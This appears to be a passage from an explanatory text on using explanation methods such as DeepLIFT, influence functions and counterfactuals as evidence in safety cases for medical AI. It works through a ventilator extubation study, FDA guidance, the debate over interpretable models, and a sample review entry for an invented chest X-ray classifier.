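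The main claim was that the network met the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely" (extubation means removing the tube). A reviewer could object to this without looking at any evidence, because the requirement doesn't quantify "timely". It should state how many hours early or late counts as a failure and how often each may happen. Early and late removal cause different harms, so they need separate limits.

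To justify their choice of model, Jia and colleagues compared six types:

| Model | AUC | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.923 | ±0.010 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | ±0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 | ±0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 | ±0.008 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 | ±0.031 |
| Random forest | 0.748 | ±0.040 |

An interval of ±0.000 can't account for chance differences between patients, so these intervals probably measure variation between training runs. In a related paper on the same task, McDermid and colleagues tested on 231 admissions. If these were split evenly between ready and not ready, chance alone would give logistic regression an interval of about ±0.05. The convolutional network's lead of 0.096 is probably too large to be due to chance.

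The comparison may not have been fair to the other models. In the related paper, an ordinary deep network and a convolutional network both had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94, far above the 0.784 for the ordinary network here. The set-ups may have differed, but the gap suggests that a model's score depends heavily on how developers build and tune it. A reviewer should ask for a comparison in which logistic regression gets equally careful tuning and the same information about each patient's recent history.

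### Which patients to train on

Some patients in the records needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues suspected that these failed extubations would teach the network to remove tubes too early, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy differed only slightly. They randomly picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without failed extubations correctly predicted that this patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

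Influence functions ranked the training examples by their effect on this prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore left these patients out of the training data.

This is a sensible use of an explainer, but the evidence is weak. Three out of 15 is 20%, which would be unsurprising if failed extubations made up about a fifth of the training data. The analysis also covers only one test patient. A stronger test would compare how often each network is right across all the patients on whom they disagree. If there were 20 such patients and the network trained without failed extubations was right about 15 of them, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The researchers should also repeat the training from several random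 starting points, since two networks trained on identical data can disagree about some patients.

In practice, the network will be used on patients whose extubation would fail, and a wrong "ready" is especially dangerous for them. Even if these patients don't belong in the training data, the test data for the safety case should include enough of them to estimate how often the network would wrongly recommend removing the tube.

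### Features that doctors recognise

To check that the network used medically valid features, Jia and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT attributions over the whole dataset. The top five features were the patient's sedation level, the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator's mode, the peak airway pressure and the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath. Several of these matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilation, which requires, for instance, that patients be "cooperative and pain free". Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero, as the researchers expected.

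Such a comparison can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't show. In the related paper, the two networks had accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%, but age and gender were more important in the ordinary deep network than in the convolutional one. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the convolutional network is less biased, because ignoring a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias. They think the attributions would help regulators ask the right questions.

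Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence that the network is right. Doctors choose the ventilator's mode, the oxygen level and the end-of-breath pressure, and they may change these settings because they already plan to remove the tube. A network could learn to detect signs of that plan rather than signs of the patient's condition, much as an X-ray classifier can use a chest drain that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. The network's AUC would be high and its top features would look medically sensible, but doctors would learn little from it beyond what they had already decided.

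To investigate this, the researchers could test the network on hours before the doctors began changing the settings, or retrain it without the features that doctors control. They could also test it at a hospital where doctors have different habits.

The near-zero scores for age and gender also need checking. The reference input had the lowest value of every feature, so if the data coded gender as 0 or 1, DeepLIFT would always give gender an attribution of zero for patients coded 0. Positive and negative attributions can also cancel out when averaged. Changing only the recorded age or gender and counting how often the network's answer changes would avoid both problems.

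### Three counterfactuals for one patient

Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals as evidence of robustness. For one 78-year-old woman, the network gave a score of 0.93 for continuing ventilation, where anything above 0.5 means "continue". An explainer called DiCE found three altered versions of her record that changed the answer:

| | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
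| Score for continuing | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Breathing trial | No result | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| End-of-breath pressure | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ventilator mode | As recorded | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Other features changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The smallest change DiCE found that alters the network's answer involves five features. The researchers conclude that at least five must change, which suggests that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one feature. However, DiCE doesn't try all 15,275 ways to choose between one and four of the 25 features, so a smaller change might be enough. All three versions share the same three changes, so an obvious next step is to run the network with only those three. If the answer changes, the true minimum is three or fewer.

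The shared changes also strengthen the suspicion that the network follows the doctors' decisions. Doctors use a spontaneous breathing trial to test whether a patient can manage without the ventilator. Passing is good evidence of readiness, but a network that predicts readiness only after a patient passes may add little to the trial.

Analysing one patient can't show that the network is robust, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer would want the same analysis for many patients, including some the network classifies as ready, because an unstable "ready" prediction is more dangerous than an unstable "not ready" one. It would also help to vary each measurement within its normal error and count how often the prediction changes.

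Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could also help doctors plan treatment, although nobody had used the network on patients. Using counterfactuals this way would need particular care, because lowering the end-of-breath pressure could change the network's answer without improving the patient's ability to breathe.

The safety case leaves several claims unfinished, including those about data quality, technical correctness and robustness. The researchers say their evidence doesn't justify using the network on patients and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

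### Explanations in newer AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence used in AI safety cases into seven families: empirical tests, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgment, formal proofs, data from real use, and mechanistic or interpretability evidence. Attributions belong to the last family. The review lists only six studies as core examples of it, compared with about 40 for empirical tests. Safety cases have therefore rarely used explanations, but these counts don't measure how strong such evidence is.

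Lee and colleagues consider this kind of evidence most useful for arguments about causes. In one such argument, developers observe a failure, test competing explanations for it, remove the cause and verify the repair. For the invented classifier, developers would trace the false diagnoses to the tag, repair the classifier and test it on new images.

The review also found that many studies claimed a system was no worse than another without establishing that the other was safe. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring of the system in use, and many didn't state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. An attribution map with no record of the model version, baseline or choice of images would have the same weakness.

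Researchers who study the internals of large models take a similar view of their own methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats interpretability as one layer of protection among several. It points out that many studies make the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

### What the US medical device regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

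In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers for a risk management file, a description of the model's features and how they were selected, and performance figures with confidence intervals. It also asks them to break down the results by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity, hospital and equipment, and to report any differences between the model version they tested and the one they will release.

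The agency warns of "spurious learnings", in which a model uses a peculiarity of the study data instead of the disease. It says these are particularly hard to identify in complex models, and recommends subgroup analysis and varied test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate. Three sites would be better than the single hospital in the ventilator study, but too few to rule out failure at many others.

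If a device shows doctors heatmaps that they can turn on or off, its manufacturer should describe this option and how it might affect the doctors' decisions. The manufacturer could therefore need a trial with doctors even if the heatmaps are faithful.

Rules for generative AI devices are at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on them in the 2027 fiscal year.

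### Using a model that needs no explainer

Some researchers would avoid explainers in high-stakes decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that an explanation added to an opaque model "must be wrong" in some respect, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. She would instead use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights.

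In the invented classifier, anyone who reads z = L + 3T − 2 can see that the tag counts three times as much as the disease evidence, without choosing a baseline or an explainer. The simple formula didn't prevent the shortcut, but it made the shortcut easy to find. This advantage depends on inputs with a clear meaning. If another network calculates L from the X-ray, that network may contain its own shortcut.

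McDermid and colleagues reply that simple models are often less powerful, so developers have to weigh performance against interpretability. In the ventilator study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.827, which means it misranked 17.3% of pairs of one patient who was ready and one who was not. The convolutional network misranked 7.7%. If that difference holds in use, insisting on the simpler model could harm patients. Jia and colleagues add that even a simple type of model can be hard to understand when it has many features.

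Rudin's argument is strongest when a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, and Jia and colleagues agree that developers should then choose the readable one. Their comparison doesn't show whether a readable model could have matched the opaque ones here, because it left out generalised additive models. These add up a separate curve for each feature and can capture more than logistic regression while remaining fairly readable. Developers who choose an opaque model should have to show that they seriously tried to build a readable one.

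A partial explanation, such as "removing this tag changes the answer", can be exactly right even though it leaves out most of what the model does. The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore also too strong if it covers partial ones.

### When to repeat the check

Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. Jia and colleagues say that developers should generate new explanations whenever they update the model, and the other tests need repeating too. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

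| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | All tests and explanations, and the checks of the explainer |
| Developers move the decision threshold | Accuracy in each group and tests that change the input |
| A new hospital, scanner or image-processing program | Variation tests and explainer checks on the new data |
| Somebody suspects another shortcut | A test that changes only that feature |
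| Monitoring shows more errors or a change in the inputs | Accuracy on newly labelled images, then explanations of the errors |

Moving the threshold is easy to overlook because it does not change the attributions of the score, even if the classifier then misses every diseased patient, as in the earlier example.

Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model outside the user's control. A hospital can check for this by keeping a fixed set of images, regularly rerunning the model on them, and comparing the scores with those recorded earlier. Any unexplained difference would mean that the old evidence may no longer apply.

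In the United States, manufacturers can plan some updates in advance. The FDA's final guidance on such plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that an approved plan lets a manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require one. A plan for the chest classifier could allow retraining on new images from the same hospitals if each new version passed the original tag test on fresh images.

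### An entry for the invented classifier

Suppose the developers submit the repaired classifier, z = 2L − 1, to a reviewer who can run it but can't see the formula. The reviewer's entry for the tag might look like this, with invented test results:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On chest X-rays of adults from hospitals A, B and C, adding or removing a tag changes at most 1% of answers |
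| Assumptions | Future patients resemble those in the test, and the hospitals keep their current tag designs |
| Evidence from tests | Adding or removing a tag changed none of the answers on 300 new images, each from a different patient, so the upper bound is 1.0% at 95% confidence |
| Evidence from explanations | Interventional Shapley values gave the tag 0 in all 300 images, and the same explainer found a planted tag in another network |
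| Counter-evidence | Before the repair, adding or removing a tag changed every answer. The repaired classifier also misses every diseased patient when the signs of disease fade to half strength, which counts against the main safety claim |
| Remaining doubt | The classifier may use another sign of the hospital, such as brightness. The original test set has only one image in each of the two rare groups, too few to show an error rate of at most 5% |
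| Decision | Accept the claim about tags, but not yet the claim that the classifier is safe to use |
| Next tests | Change the brightness alone, ask radiologists whether they can still see the faded signs, and test at least 86 new images in each of the four groups |
| Repeat the tag test if | Developers retrain the model or move its threshold, a hospital changes its tags, scanners or image processing, the classifier goes to a new hospital, or its scores on the fixed images change |

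If the network made no errors on 86 test images from each group, the developers would have 95% confidence that all four error rates are at most 5%. If hospital B then introduced a larger tag, the developers would have to repeat the tag test with the new design before relying on the claim there.
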